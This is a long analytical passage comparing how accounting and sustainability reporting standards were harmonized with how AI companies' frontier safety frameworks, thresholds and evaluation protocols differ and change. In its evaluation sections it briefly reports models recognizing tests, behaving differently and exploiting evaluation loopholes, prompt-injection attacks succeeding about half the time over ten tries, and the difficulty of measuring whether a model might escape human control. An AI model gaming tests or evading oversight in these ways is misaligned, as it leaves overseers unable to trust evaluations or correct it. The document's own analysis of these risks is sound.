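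The SEC could also leave the 2007 rule in place but narrow the definition of a "foreign private issuer", the status that lets a company file IFRS accounts without reconciling them to US GAAP. Companies that lost the status would generally have to use US GAAP. The SEC asked for comments on the definition in June 2025 (SEC 2025).

The SEC has not yet acted on either idea. On May 19, 2026, it proposed simpler categories for listed companies but deliberately limited the effect on foreign companies pending its broader review, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cleary Discusses SEC’s Proposed Filer Status Framework and Expanded Disclosure Relief* (2026). Troutman's later client alert, *Foreign Private Issuers Have You Assessed Your Status Under U.S. Securities Law*, confirmed that the SEC had still not formally proposed any change to the foreign issuer rules.

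## How were rival sustainability reporting frameworks combined?

The second board that worried Atkins came out of a merger. Since the late 1990s, several private organizations had written rival frameworks for sustainability reporting, in which companies describe matters such as carbon emissions and working conditions. Between 2020 and 2023, the main frameworks for investors merged into one set of international standards. The earlier frameworks were private and mostly voluntary, like today's AI safety frameworks, and far fewer laws and contracts depended on them than on US GAAP.

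### Five frameworks, two kinds of reader

CDP, CDSB, GRI, IIRC and SASB explained how their work differed in a joint paper, *Statement of Intent to Work Together Towards Comprehensive Corporate Reporting* (2020). The table below shows the frameworks of four of them, along with the TCFD, a task force of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system. The fifth, CDP, runs an environmental questionnaire that more than 8,400 companies used in 2019.

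| Framework | What companies reported | Main readers |
|---|---|---|
| Global Reporting Initiative (GRI) | Their significant effects on the economy, the environment and people | Workers, communities, governments, customers and investors |
| Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB) | Issues likely to affect their finances, with separate measures for each industry | Investors and lenders |
| Climate Disclosure Standards Board (CDSB) | Environmental risks and opportunities, under the same principles for every industry | Investors |
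| Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) | How they govern, plan for, manage and measure climate risk | Investors and lenders |
| Integrated reporting framework (IIRC) | How they create value from six kinds of resources, including money, staff and nature | Mainly investors |

Accountants call information material if leaving it out could change a reader's decisions, so what counts as material depends on the reader. A factory might legally discharge waste into a river and cost fishing businesses downstream $5 million a year. Under GRI's standards, the company should report the damage if it is among the company's most significant effects. Under SASB's, it would report the damage only if its own finances might suffer, perhaps because a lawsuit seemed likely. If the government later proposed a charge for polluting the river, the waste would start to matter to investors too.

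Companies often had to deal with several frameworks at once. BlackRock, one of the world's largest asset managers, asked the companies it invested in to follow both SASB's industry guidelines and the TCFD's recommendations. GRI's standards board wrote in *A powerful interim step towards a single, coherent global set of reporting* (2020) that companies wanted simpler reporting most of all. The board expected "genuine harmonization" very soon.

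### From a joint statement to a common standard

The five organizations wanted companies to collect information on each topic once and use it for different readers. GRI would consult widely to find the topics on which companies had important effects, and SASB would identify which of these also mattered financially. The plan already separated the standards by reader. Those for investors would sit "under one roof" with accounting standards, while GRI's would form a separate building block.

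The organizations were also under some pressure to act. The European Commission had announced plans for its own standards in January 2020, and IOSCO, the association of securities regulators, took up the subject that April. In June the trustees of the IFRS Foundation, which oversees the IASB, decided to consult the public on whether the foundation should set sustainability standards. Accounting Today's *IFRS Foundation forms International Sustainability Standards Board, consolidates VRF and CDSB* attributed the eventual merger to demands from investors and IOSCO's regulators.

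SASB and the integrated reporting council merged in June 2021 to form the Value Reporting Foundation. The IFRS Foundation announced the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) on November 3, 2021, at the UN climate summit in Glasgow. The IFRS Foundation then absorbed CDSB in January 2022 and the Value Reporting Foundation that August.

The ISSB issued its first two standards on June 26, 2023. IFRS S1 covers sustainability-related risks and opportunities in general, and IFRS S2 covers climate, including greenhouse gas emissions. The TCFD disbanded the same year, and the IFRS Foundation took over monitoring climate disclosures.

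IOSCO (2023) endorsed both standards within a month, less than two years after the board's creation. The international accounting standards took 27 years to receive the same approval. Neither endorsement was binding. In 2023, IOSCO called on regulators in 130 jurisdictions to consider ways to "adopt, apply or otherwise be informed by" the standards. The SEC had a seat on the IOSCO board at the time, but this did not commit the United States to using the standards.

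### Why the merger was fast

SASB, CDSB and the integrated reporting council merged into the IFRS Foundation, which already had trustees, a monitoring board of public authorities, a procedure for consulting the public, and widely used accounting standards. None of them had to submit to a direct rival, which probably made agreement easier.

The ISSB also had two prototypes to start from. Representatives of CDSB, the TCFD, the Value Reporting Foundation, the IASB and the World Economic Forum had spent six months combining their existing material into them, according to the founding announcement, which CDSB reproduced on its website. The climate prototype built on the TCFD's recommendations and added disclosures for particular industries. A company that already followed the TCFD and SASB had therefore done much of the work needed to meet it.

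Companies did not have to abandon the older standards immediately. The ISSB took charge of SASB's standards, and the IFRS Foundation (2022) encouraged companies to keep using them. This made it easier to switch, but it left the ISSB with a lot of old material to fix. In 2026 it was still revising SASB's standards a few industries at a time, and was considering changes to six technology and communications standards because of the spread of AI.

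Many of the same investors used the merging frameworks. SASB's investor advisory group had 62 members with more than $52 trillion in assets when it backed the new board, according to GlobeNewswire's *The SASB Investor Advisory Group IAG Welcomes Formation of The International Sustainability* (2021). These investors wanted comparable information from all the companies they owned, so they had little reason to defend one framework against another.

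The people best placed to defend the old frameworks also got a say in the new one. CDSB's staff joined the IFRS Foundation, and Janine Guillot, who had run the Value Reporting Foundation, became an adviser to the ISSB's chair. In an August 2022 letter on the IFRS Foundation's SASB website, Guillot wrote that three members of SASB's standards board and a director of the Value Reporting Foundation had received seats on the ISSB, which was to have 14 members.

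It is hard to tell from one merger which of these conditions mattered most, and they may all have mattered less than the organizations' own goals. SASB and the others were nonprofits that existed to write standards, and they had openly sought recognition from regulators. Joining the IFRS Foundation was a way to achieve those goals, even though it ended their independence. An AI company that gives up its safety framework loses control of rules for its own products, and possibly an advantage over its competitors, so it has much less reason to welcome a merger.

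### What stayed apart

GRI welcomed the ISSB on the day of its launch but did not join it. The two organizations agreed to coordinate in 2022, promised in 2024 to align their common disclosures, and expanded their cooperation in May 2026, according to S&P Global's *Where does the world stand on ISSB adoption?* (2026). GRI still publishes its own standards for readers who want to know how a company affects the world.

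The European Union wrote this broader purpose into law. Under its European Sustainability Reporting Standards, companies report both how sustainability issues affect their finances and their own effects on people and the environment, an approach known as double materiality. The EU company in the river example would have to consider the fishing businesses' losses even if those losses never cost it anything.

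The two approaches are compatible in principle, because a company could publish everything the ISSB requires and then add information about its effects on others. In April 2026, European regulators proposed letting companies combine the two in one report, provided that the information on effects did not obscure what investors needed. French employers and banks, among others, feared that financial topics would gain a higher status, and the regulators dropped the idea within weeks, according to TriplePundit's *Support for Global Sustainability Reporting Standards is Growing* (2026).

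The European Commission adopted revised standards on July 3, 2026. They keep double materiality but allow some choices that bring them closer to international practice. Companies can now choose whether to count emissions from sites whose operations they control or from sites whose finances they control. If a company runs a power plant for an owner that keeps the profits, and the plant emits a million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, the company counts all of it under the first method and none under the second. As with the early international accounting standards, such options make it easier to agree on a standard but harder to compare companies' reports.

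Far fewer companies now have to follow the EU rules. According to ACTMedia's *Fewer Companies Must Report Under CSRD, but ESG Data Isn’t Going Away* (2026), amendments that took effect in March 2026 limited the rules to companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in annual turnover, and member states have until March 2027 to put the change into national law. The EU cited the administrative burden on business as the reason for the change, but it kept its broad definition of what companies must report.

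In the United States, the SEC adopted climate disclosure rules in March 2024, but lawsuits kept them from taking effect. Under new leadership, the SEC stopped defending the rules in 2025. On May 29, 2026, it proposed to rescind them, arguing that they were too costly and exceeded its legal authority.

California has its own climate reporting laws. Starting November 10, 2026, SB 253 requires large companies to report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy. Starting in 2027, they must also report emissions from their suppliers and customers. A court has paused a second law, which requires companies to report climate-related financial risk. State officials let companies use IFRS S2 for that report, so the international standard has some use in the United States without federal support.

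### How far the common standards have spread

By July 22, 2026, 35 jurisdictions had adopted the ISSB's standards, up from 17 at the end of September 2025, and another 11 planned to, according to S&P Global. The 35 include jurisdictions where companies can choose whether to use the standards. By a stricter measure, the pensions magazine IPE reported in about mid-2025 that only 14 jurisdictions had made binding decisions to adopt both standards.

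Countries can also reverse adoption. Brazil, one of the first adopters, had made reporting compulsory from January 2026, but in June its regulator changed this to "comply or explain", which lets a listed company decline to use the standards if it gives its reasons. In July, South Korea instead expanded its requirement, deciding that listed companies with assets above 10 trillion won would have to report from 2028, not only those above 30 trillion.

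Malaysia, Nigeria and Singapore adopted the standards unchanged, but several others made exceptions or additions. Australia removed the references to industry-specific climate measures. Jordan made only the climate requirements mandatory. Mexico kept the text but also requires an outside check of each company's report. China added double materiality.

New Zealand offers some evidence of a network effect. It has required climate reports under its own standard since 2023, so it has something to lose by changing. In June 2026, its standard setter nevertheless proposed switching to a version of IFRS S2, partly because investors treat Australia and New Zealand as one market. The change would not become compulsory until 2033, which suggests that matching Australia is beneficial but not urgent.

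Companies' sustainability reports are slowly becoming more alike. *Onset of Mandatory Sustainability Requirements Begins to Impact Global Reporting* (O'Bannon, 2026) describes a study by accountants' organizations that found progress but also a continuing patchwork of standards. Canadian companies are settling on fewer frameworks, though their reporting practice is maturing slowly, according to *Canadian firms are consolidating sustainability reporting around fewer frameworks, says ISF* (Sustainability Online, 2026).

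### An old division with stronger defenders

In investor-focused reporting, several rival texts were harmonized into one. The ISSB calls the result a global baseline, to which governments can add stricter or broader requirements. This baseline is close to the common minimum that would be most useful for AI.

The division between the two kinds of reader remained. Eccles and Soonawalla reported in Board Agenda in 2022 that many people wondered whether confusion among private organizations was simply being replaced by confusion among government-backed ones. They asked whether the ISSB and the EU would eventually need their own version of the Norwalk Agreement. The question still looks reasonable, but the split predates the merger, since GRI and SASB already wrote for different readers in 2020. The broader approach now has the EU's legal authority behind it, and China's standards also follow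 it, so a merger of nonprofits can no longer end the split.

This could mean that private frameworks are easiest to combine before governments write them into law. The European case is weak evidence for that, because from the start the EU wanted information about companies' effects on the world. A shared purpose may matter more than timing. AI companies have an advantage here because their frameworks all aim to prevent severe harm to the public, but they would still have to agree on how much risk is acceptable.

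The shared text also leaves much of the measurement unsettled. Eccles and Soonawalla expected sustainability standards to be harder to write than accounting standards because they cover many different quantities and have no common foundation like double-entry bookkeeping. Requirements for outside checks are also still incomplete. Canada has issued standards based on the ISSB's but has no current proposal to make independent checks compulsory, according to an IAS Plus table. The EU is further along, but it was still consulting on standards for those checks in November 2026, according to Sustainability Online's *European Commission opens consultation on sustainability reporting assurance standards* (2026).

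## Are the companies' safety frameworks growing alike or staying apart?

Frontier safety frameworks have a common purpose, unlike the sustainability frameworks, and they look broadly similar. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted the common elements in twelve published frameworks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that nine had capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting a model's release, eight set conditions for halting its development, and nine said how often the company would test. All twelve described some form of accountability, but METR still considered each policy unique.

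A count like this can make frameworks look more alike than they are. If one company has a threshold only for biological weapons and another has one only for cyberattacks, both count as having thresholds, even though they share none. A better test is to compare what several companies wrote about the same risk and see whether later revisions brought their frameworks closer together.

### One risk, three texts

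Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all test whether their models could help with cyberattacks, but their frameworks treat the results very differently.

| Framework | When does a model cross the cyber threshold? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" (April 2025) | It removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and use of software flaws |
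| OpenAI, "Critical" (April 2025) | Without human help, it finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or it plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | It gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Anthropic (February 2026, unchanged in July) | No threshold |

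OpenAI defines its thresholds by what a model can do, so a tester can check for the ability directly, for instance by giving the model a protected network to attack. Google DeepMind defines its threshold by harm, so someone has to estimate how many attackers would use the model, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do, then subtract the damage they would have done without generative AI.

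Anterola and colleagues think OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same harm and are close enough to harmonize, but they point out that the same ability can meet one but not the other. Suppose a model can break into a typical well-defended company by itself, but criminals can already buy such access cheaply and their main difficulty is collecting ransoms. The model would probably reach OpenAI's High level but might not reach Google DeepMind's threshold, because it would add little to the harm criminals already cause.

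Both approaches make sense. The public cares about harm, and a list of abilities can include some that turn out not to matter. But nobody can observe expected harm in a laboratory, and Google DeepMind's text doesn't say how much harm counts as severe. Its earlier, slightly more concrete test was whether a model could cut the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more.

In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic listed advanced cyberattacks as a possible serious risk but said the right threshold and safeguards were not yet clear. It dropped the category from version 3.0 in February 2026 without settling the question, and had not restored it in version 3.4, which took effect on July 8. The company still tests its models' cyber abilities, but this policy does not require it to add safeguards, whatever the results. The policy focuses on existential threats and the destabilization of global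 systems, which may be why it leaves out cyberattacks.

Some other companies use a different kind of threshold. Meta's February 2025 framework started from catastrophic outcomes and based its thresholds on whether a model would uniquely enable someone to bring one about. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests. An outsider with the same list of requests could check that fairly easily. But the answer rate measures how well the safeguards work, and is of little use for judging how dangerous the model would be without them.

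The companies are closer on AI that speeds up AI research. Anterola and colleagues propose a limit based on the pace of progress that would cover the language of all three. The companies' own limits still differ. One of OpenAI's tests for the Critical level is whether a model makes it possible to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months in a row. Anthropic's threshold includes a doubling of the normal pace, if AI plausibly caused much of it. If a generation normally takes 20 weeks, Anthropic's threshold could apply when AI cuts that to 10 weeks, while this OpenAI test would require a cut to 4 weeks.

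### A Critical model at one company

In September 2026, OpenAI rated Astra Critical, a level that other companies don't define. When it warned in August that Astra might reach this level, OpenAI listed new controls, including isolated testing environments, restricted network access, and monitoring of Astra's written reasoning whenever the model acted as an agent. It paused the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet those controls and let the rest continue.

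On a generous reading, OpenAI followed its own rule for Critical models, because the framework required a halt only until the company had specified the safeguards. A stricter reader could object that OpenAI wrote the safeguards while preparing the model for release and also judged whether they were good enough. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety testing, is dated September 3, two days after the company announced the Critical rating.

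OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. Its announcement of the rating still linked to the 2025 version, so the company apparently had not updated it.

If Google DeepMind had built the same model, it would presumably have crossed the company's one cyber threshold, but the company had no higher level to assign it. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. Because OpenAI was the only one of the three with a rating for that danger, someone who compared just the published ratings might conclude that it alone had a dangerous model.

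Companies can also be stricter than their frameworks. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on November 30, 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold that could have triggered the pause, but an April revision had made explicit that the company could pause whenever it thought best. The absence of a threshold is therefore a poor guide to what a company will do. But a company can also end a voluntary pause whenever it chooses.

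### What the companies changed, and why

Anthropic publishes a dated list of its revisions with the reasons for each, and OpenAI's 2025 framework includes a change log. The table below lists the main changes to the three frameworks after their first versions.

| Date | Company | Main changes | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Added a threshold for AI research; replaced fixed tests with a general case that a model is far from danger; extended the testing interval from three months to six | The best tests change often, and three months led to rushed work |
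| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Added recommended security levels and an approach to deceptive models | Anyone who steals a model can remove most of its safeguards |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Added a threshold for help to state weapons programs; dropped a promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Dangerous abilities don't come in neat levels |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Dropped persuasion; moved nuclear risks to a research list; removed the "low" and "medium" levels | Persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm, and the lower levels played no part in its work |
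| May 2025 | Anthropic | Excluded sophisticated insiders from a security standard | The threats in question did not depend much on insiders stealing the model |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Added harmful manipulation; expanded its approach to misaligned models | Models might change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Separated its own plans from recommendations for the industry; dropped cyberattacks; added safety roadmaps and risk reports | One company can't keep the total risk low |
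| April to July 2026 | Anthropic | Revised the AI research threshold twice and a weapons threshold once; strengthened outside review; narrowed staff access to unredacted risk reports | Unclear wording, a better match with the threats, and secrecy |

Many of these reasons are good. In 2024 Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late because its staff wanted to do them properly, and a rule that penalizes careful work should be revised. The AI research threshold also seems hard to write. In its July 2026 text, Anthropic clarified that a model has not crossed the threshold if AI makes research much faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace stays constant because something else is slowing it down.

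But Anthropic often replaced a specific requirement with a more general one. The October 2024 version of its policy removed rules about spending 1% of a model's computing power on bringing out its abilities and about keeping a sixfold safety margin. GovAI notes that Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. As late as May 2025, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 went much further than the earlier changes. Anthropic now unconditionally plans strict safeguards only where it expects to achieve them alone. For the most capable models, it recommends that every developer make "a strong argument" for safety.

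This flexibility is useful when nobody knows which tests will matter next year, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to show that the company broke a rule. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. More companies could probably agree to language this general, but their agreement would mean less because they could interpret it differently.

Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, eight days before it first applied the standard to a model, and OpenAI began rewriting its framework as Astra approached the Critical level. People may read a rule more carefully when they are about to use it, but that is also when they have the strongest reason to weaken it. The companies' stated reasons don't show which mattered more.

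OpenAI and Google DeepMind moved in opposite directions on persuasion. OpenAI's first framework included a persuasion category, with a Critical level for content that could get almost anyone to act against their own interests. The company dropped the category in April 2025, saying that persuasion mostly called for society-wide solutions. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this "entirely unpersuasive", since a problem can need a response from both society and the company. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework five months later.

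OpenAI dropped harmful manipulation from its own framework, but has since set risk tiers for it in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, its separate 2026 document on legal requirements.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Companies increasingly say what they will do if competitors are less careful. This is a practical concern because safeguards can be expensive. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it strengthened its monitoring in August 2026, after a breach at the AI platform Hugging Face that involved its models and after early evidence about Astra. Constantin put the extra computing power needed for the new monitoring at about 20%. A rival that skipped the monitoring could use that computing power to build better models.

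Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company may lower its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protections. It must first judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

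Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempts to misuse a model, and a rival releases an equally capable model with safeguards that stop 60%. OpenAI could drop to 65% and still be more protective than the rival. Other companies with the same clause could follow, and a new developer at 30% might then lead them all to weaken their safeguards again. The condition about overall risk should limit this, but it becomes easier to meet once a poorly protected model is available. Google DeepMind's rule of taking rival models into account could have a similar effect.

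Anthropic's version can also push safeguards up. Its main commitments apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
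- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their protections, and delay its own work until it does.

For models in general, Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any clearly better safeguard that it could copy at a similar cost, but it does not necessarily promise a delay. If it relies heavily on a comparison with rivals to justify going ahead, its board and a separate trust that helps choose the board must both approve. It must also publish a comparison of its models and safeguards with those of its rivals.

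Neither of the main commitments applies when several companies are close together and at least one is careless, which is probably the most likely situation. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in that case, and its pause in November makes that more believable.

All of these clauses require a company to compare its safeguards with those of other companies, which is very difficult because each company runs its own tests. OpenAI has to show that it is more protective than a rival, and Anthropic needs strong evidence about all its competitors. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Companies that want to keep such promises therefore have their own reason to want a shared way of measuring safeguards.

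### How much do companies copy from one another?

In footnotes to its 2025 framework, OpenAI says it took the idea of separate reports on capabilities and safeguards partly from Anthropic, and that Meta's framework helped inform its criteria for choosing which risks to track. According to Anthropic's chief executive, such copying happens when new employees tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and those companies then become more interested in the practice (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, but the footnotes do support the claim that a competitor adopted an idea from Anthropic.

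In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the French nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

The researchers also calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, 20 percentage points above the best actual framework. The gap exists because different companies lead on different criteria, and none has adopted all the best practices its competitors have already published.

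The gap between this combined score and the median was largest for governance, at 75% against 20%. This is a little surprising, because companies could borrow governance arrangements from other industries without any new science. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero, while Anthropic scored 75%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on setting a clear limit to the risk they would accept.

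These figures reflect what companies had written, which may differ from what the companies do. Stelling and colleagues gave credit for having a commitment without judging its quality, and they scored Anthropic's policy before its 2026 rewrite. The scoring also involved judgment, and one of the scorers was the lead author of the standard they used, so a low score partly reflects disagreement with SaferAI about what a framework should contain. These limits don't much affect the main point about copying, because the same criteria applied to every company.

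Ziosi and colleagues' Oxford comparison of the frameworks with international risk standards supports the finding on risk limits. Under those standards, an organization should decide what risk it will accept and then check its results against that decision. Companies can't make that check unless they explain how their test results relate to harm. Most of the frameworks are alike in leaving out this explanation, which would make their thresholds comparable.

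SaferAI also found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. An earlier commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, described the 2025 revision as more sensibly structured than the previous version, but not much of a commitment because it did not say how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

### Has the format settled while the content keeps moving?

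Judging by METR's count, companies seem to have settled on a format but are still working out what to put in it. Most frameworks combine thresholds, tests, safeguards and internal approval. In May 2026, more than two years after the first version, OpenAI still called its framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Meanwhile, the content has changed a lot. Anthropic, for example, has repeatedly tried to define automated AI research.

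The history of the reports that OpenAI borrowed from Anthropic is good evidence against this view. Anthropic introduced capability and safeguards reports in October 2024, and OpenAI adopted something similar in April 2025. The two companies shared a format for ten months, until Anthropic replaced its reports with broader risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months rather than with each new model.

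Anthropic has also moved much of its detail into a separate roadmap of public goals, which it does not treat as firm commitments. It removes goals as it completes them. One was to get around its own biological weapons filters at least as well as the outside participants it rewards for doing so through its bug bounty. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met that goal in October, almost three months early. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that the company also plans to publish a new policy framework on the pace of AI development by that date.

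Some of the content, however, has been fairly stable. OpenAI's cyber thresholds had the same wording in August 2026 as in April 2025, and its threshold for helping novices make biological weapons still resembles Anthropic's. The hypothesis is therefore only partly right. Companies agree on the basic elements of a framework, but the format is still changing at Anthropic, which started the practice. The frameworks' content is more alike on biology and AI research than on cyberattacks, where the gap widened in 2026.

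The four signs of entrenchment mostly point the same way. Anthropic has revised its framework often, issuing five versions between February and July 2026. OpenAI's record is more mixed, because it left the safeguards for Critical models unspecified for well over a year and addressed them only when it had such a model.

Outsiders have started to build on the frameworks, which is the clearest of the four signs. California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework. But OpenAI and Anthropic both handle legal requirements in separate documents, which leaves them freer to change their original frameworks.

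It is harder to tell whether companies are keeping their differences despite recognizing a better alternative. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both want similar protections across the industry but have not agreed on which ones, so neither is rejecting a text it considers better than its own. We also can't yet check whether companies seek exemptions from a common rule, because no such rule exists.

The difficulty of changing an existing framework therefore explains little of the difference between the texts so far. Anthropic replaced its entire policy in February 2026 and revised the new one four times in five months, which it could hardly have done if changing the wording were hard. The companies seem to differ mainly because they disagree about the risks and want to stay free to change their minds. They could adopt a common text fairly easily, but a company could drop it just as easily if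 nothing else bound the company to it.

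## Are the companies' evaluation methods becoming entrenched?

Changing an evaluation protocol takes more work than rewording a framework, because staff have to write new tasks, adapt the software, check the scoring and work out what the new scores mean. If AI safety practices are becoming entrenched, the tests should therefore be the first part to stop changing. So far, individual tests seem to change too quickly to become entrenched. But each company still chooses its own tests, and outside reviewers work under terms that differ from company to company.

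### How one model gets two results

Two laboratories could test the same model's ability to carry out cyberattacks under these invented protocols:

| Part of the protocol | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Short hacking puzzles | A copy of a company's network |
| Tools | None | A command line, web search and purpose-built software |
| Effort to bring out the ability | Two days of adjusting the instructions | Six weeks, including extra training |
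| Attempts per task | One | Ten |
| Safeguards | On | Off |
| Rule for raising a warning | The model solves more than half of the tasks | The model completes one whole attack |

If Laboratory A tested a model with safeguards on and Laboratory B tested a similar model with them off, Laboratory B would probably report a much more dangerous model, though neither would have cheated. Testing with safeguards on shows what an ordinary customer could get the model to do. Testing with them off shows what someone could do after stealing the model or finding a way around its filters. A company needs to know both, but there is little to learn from comparing one company's result with safeguards on to another's with them off.

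Tools matter more now that companies test agents, which combine a model with a harness, the software that lets it carry out tasks. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in October 2026 that a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). She also said that reproducing a test may require a model's weights, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not release for their most capable models.

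Making test results easier to compare can also make the test less realistic. Anterola and colleagues based part of their cyber estimate on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Every model starts with the same foothold inside the network, so the results are comparable, but the test doesn't measure how well a model could break in.

Models can also behave differently because they recognize a test. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models were doing this more often, and were also exploiting loopholes in evaluations more often. A laboratory with crude, obvious tests could therefore see better behavior than one with realistic tests, even from the same model.

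### Thirty percent or 83 percent

A model that solves a task 30% of the time has about a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of failing five independent attempts in a row, so it succeeds at least once about 83% of the time. If a company has set its limit at 50%, the model is below the limit with one attempt but exceeds it with just two, which give it a 51% chance of success.

Which figure is more useful depends on the threat. A hacker can usually see whether an attempt worked and try again if it didn't, so 83% is closer to the real danger. A novice following laboratory instructions may not be able to tell a good answer from a bad one, so getting one right answer in five might not help much, and 30% is probably the better guide.

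A model's average score with one attempt per task is not enough to calculate its score with five. If a model scores 30% on 100 tasks because it has a 30% chance of solving each one, five attempts will raise its expected score to 83%. If it always solves 30 of the tasks and never solves the other 70, its score will stay at 30%. Most real results presumably fall between these two cases. A company that kept the result of every attempt could convert between the two scores, so something like an accountant's reconciliation would be possible. Those records could not show how the model would have done with better tools.

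The number of attempts also affects how strong safeguards look. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers who hid instructions in the material a model reads could get past its defenses about half the time when they had ten tries. If those tries were independent and equally likely to work, each would succeed only about 7% of the time. A company could then accurately describe the same defenses as stopping about 93% of attempts or about half of attackers who try ten times.

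### The same data, read differently

People who look at the same data can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. A recent example is the question of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, where METR staff worked from August to October 2026. METR used Anthropic's version of a public index of AI models' general ability. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on this index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer, and other reasonable choices in the analysis gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9.

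These differences matter because Anthropic's threshold for AI research includes a doubling of the normal pace. METR offered two explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. The index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, or other companies may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks. If the first is right, Anthropic's progress sped up less than it seemed.

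Anthropic told the public in August that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version of the report was less definite. It gave a central estimate just under two and described this as more likely too high than too low, but it also described a true figure above two as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was accurate, but "roughly two" would have given readers a better idea of how close the company was.

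In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR and Anthropic had the same private data, so settling this would have required a shared rule for handling estimates almost exactly at the threshold, as well as a shared test.

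### What could hold a company's protocol in place?

The tests themselves are often private, and for good reasons. A published test can end up in a model's training data, and some biology questions are dangerous to publish. But as Anterola and colleagues note, private tests make it hard for outsiders to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. Private tests are also an asset to a company, which would lose some of their value by switching to a common test.

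Thresholds can come to depend on a particular test. xAI's limit is that a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests, which is meaningful only for a given list of requests. With a harder list, a model with the same safeguards might answer 1 in 10, and xAI would have to choose a new limit or accept that it had failed the old one.

Anthropic's doubling threshold relies on a series of past results, which is harder to replace. To say that progress is twice as fast as before, the company needs to know how fast it was before. METR used March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline, and a different index would need a new one. Companies have an advantage over accountants here because they can run a new test on an old model if they still have it. This takes computing power and staff time, including work to make old models run with the new software, but it is much better than reconstructing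 a company's accounts from ten years ago.

Outside evaluators also learn one company's methods. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, had worked with OpenAI on several studies before it agreed to place staff there in November 2026. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, is due to spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behavior, and the two plan a fuller assessment in early 2027. Transluce might find faults that lead OpenAI to replace some of these tests, but favorable findings would give OpenAI another reason to keep tests that no other company uses.

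### Why the tests keep changing anyway

However, models keep outgrowing the tests, as Anthropic's models outgrew its quick biology tests. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists a research note on simulating work with models that can complete 200-hour tasks. Evaluators are evidently trying to prepare for abilities that would be slow and expensive to test directly.

A test can also lose its value before a model reaches the top score. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to do well on published tests of good behavior. She writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and that companies do not make standardized claims that outsiders could check. This makes it harder to adopt a common test now, but it also gives companies little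 reason to defend their current tests for long.

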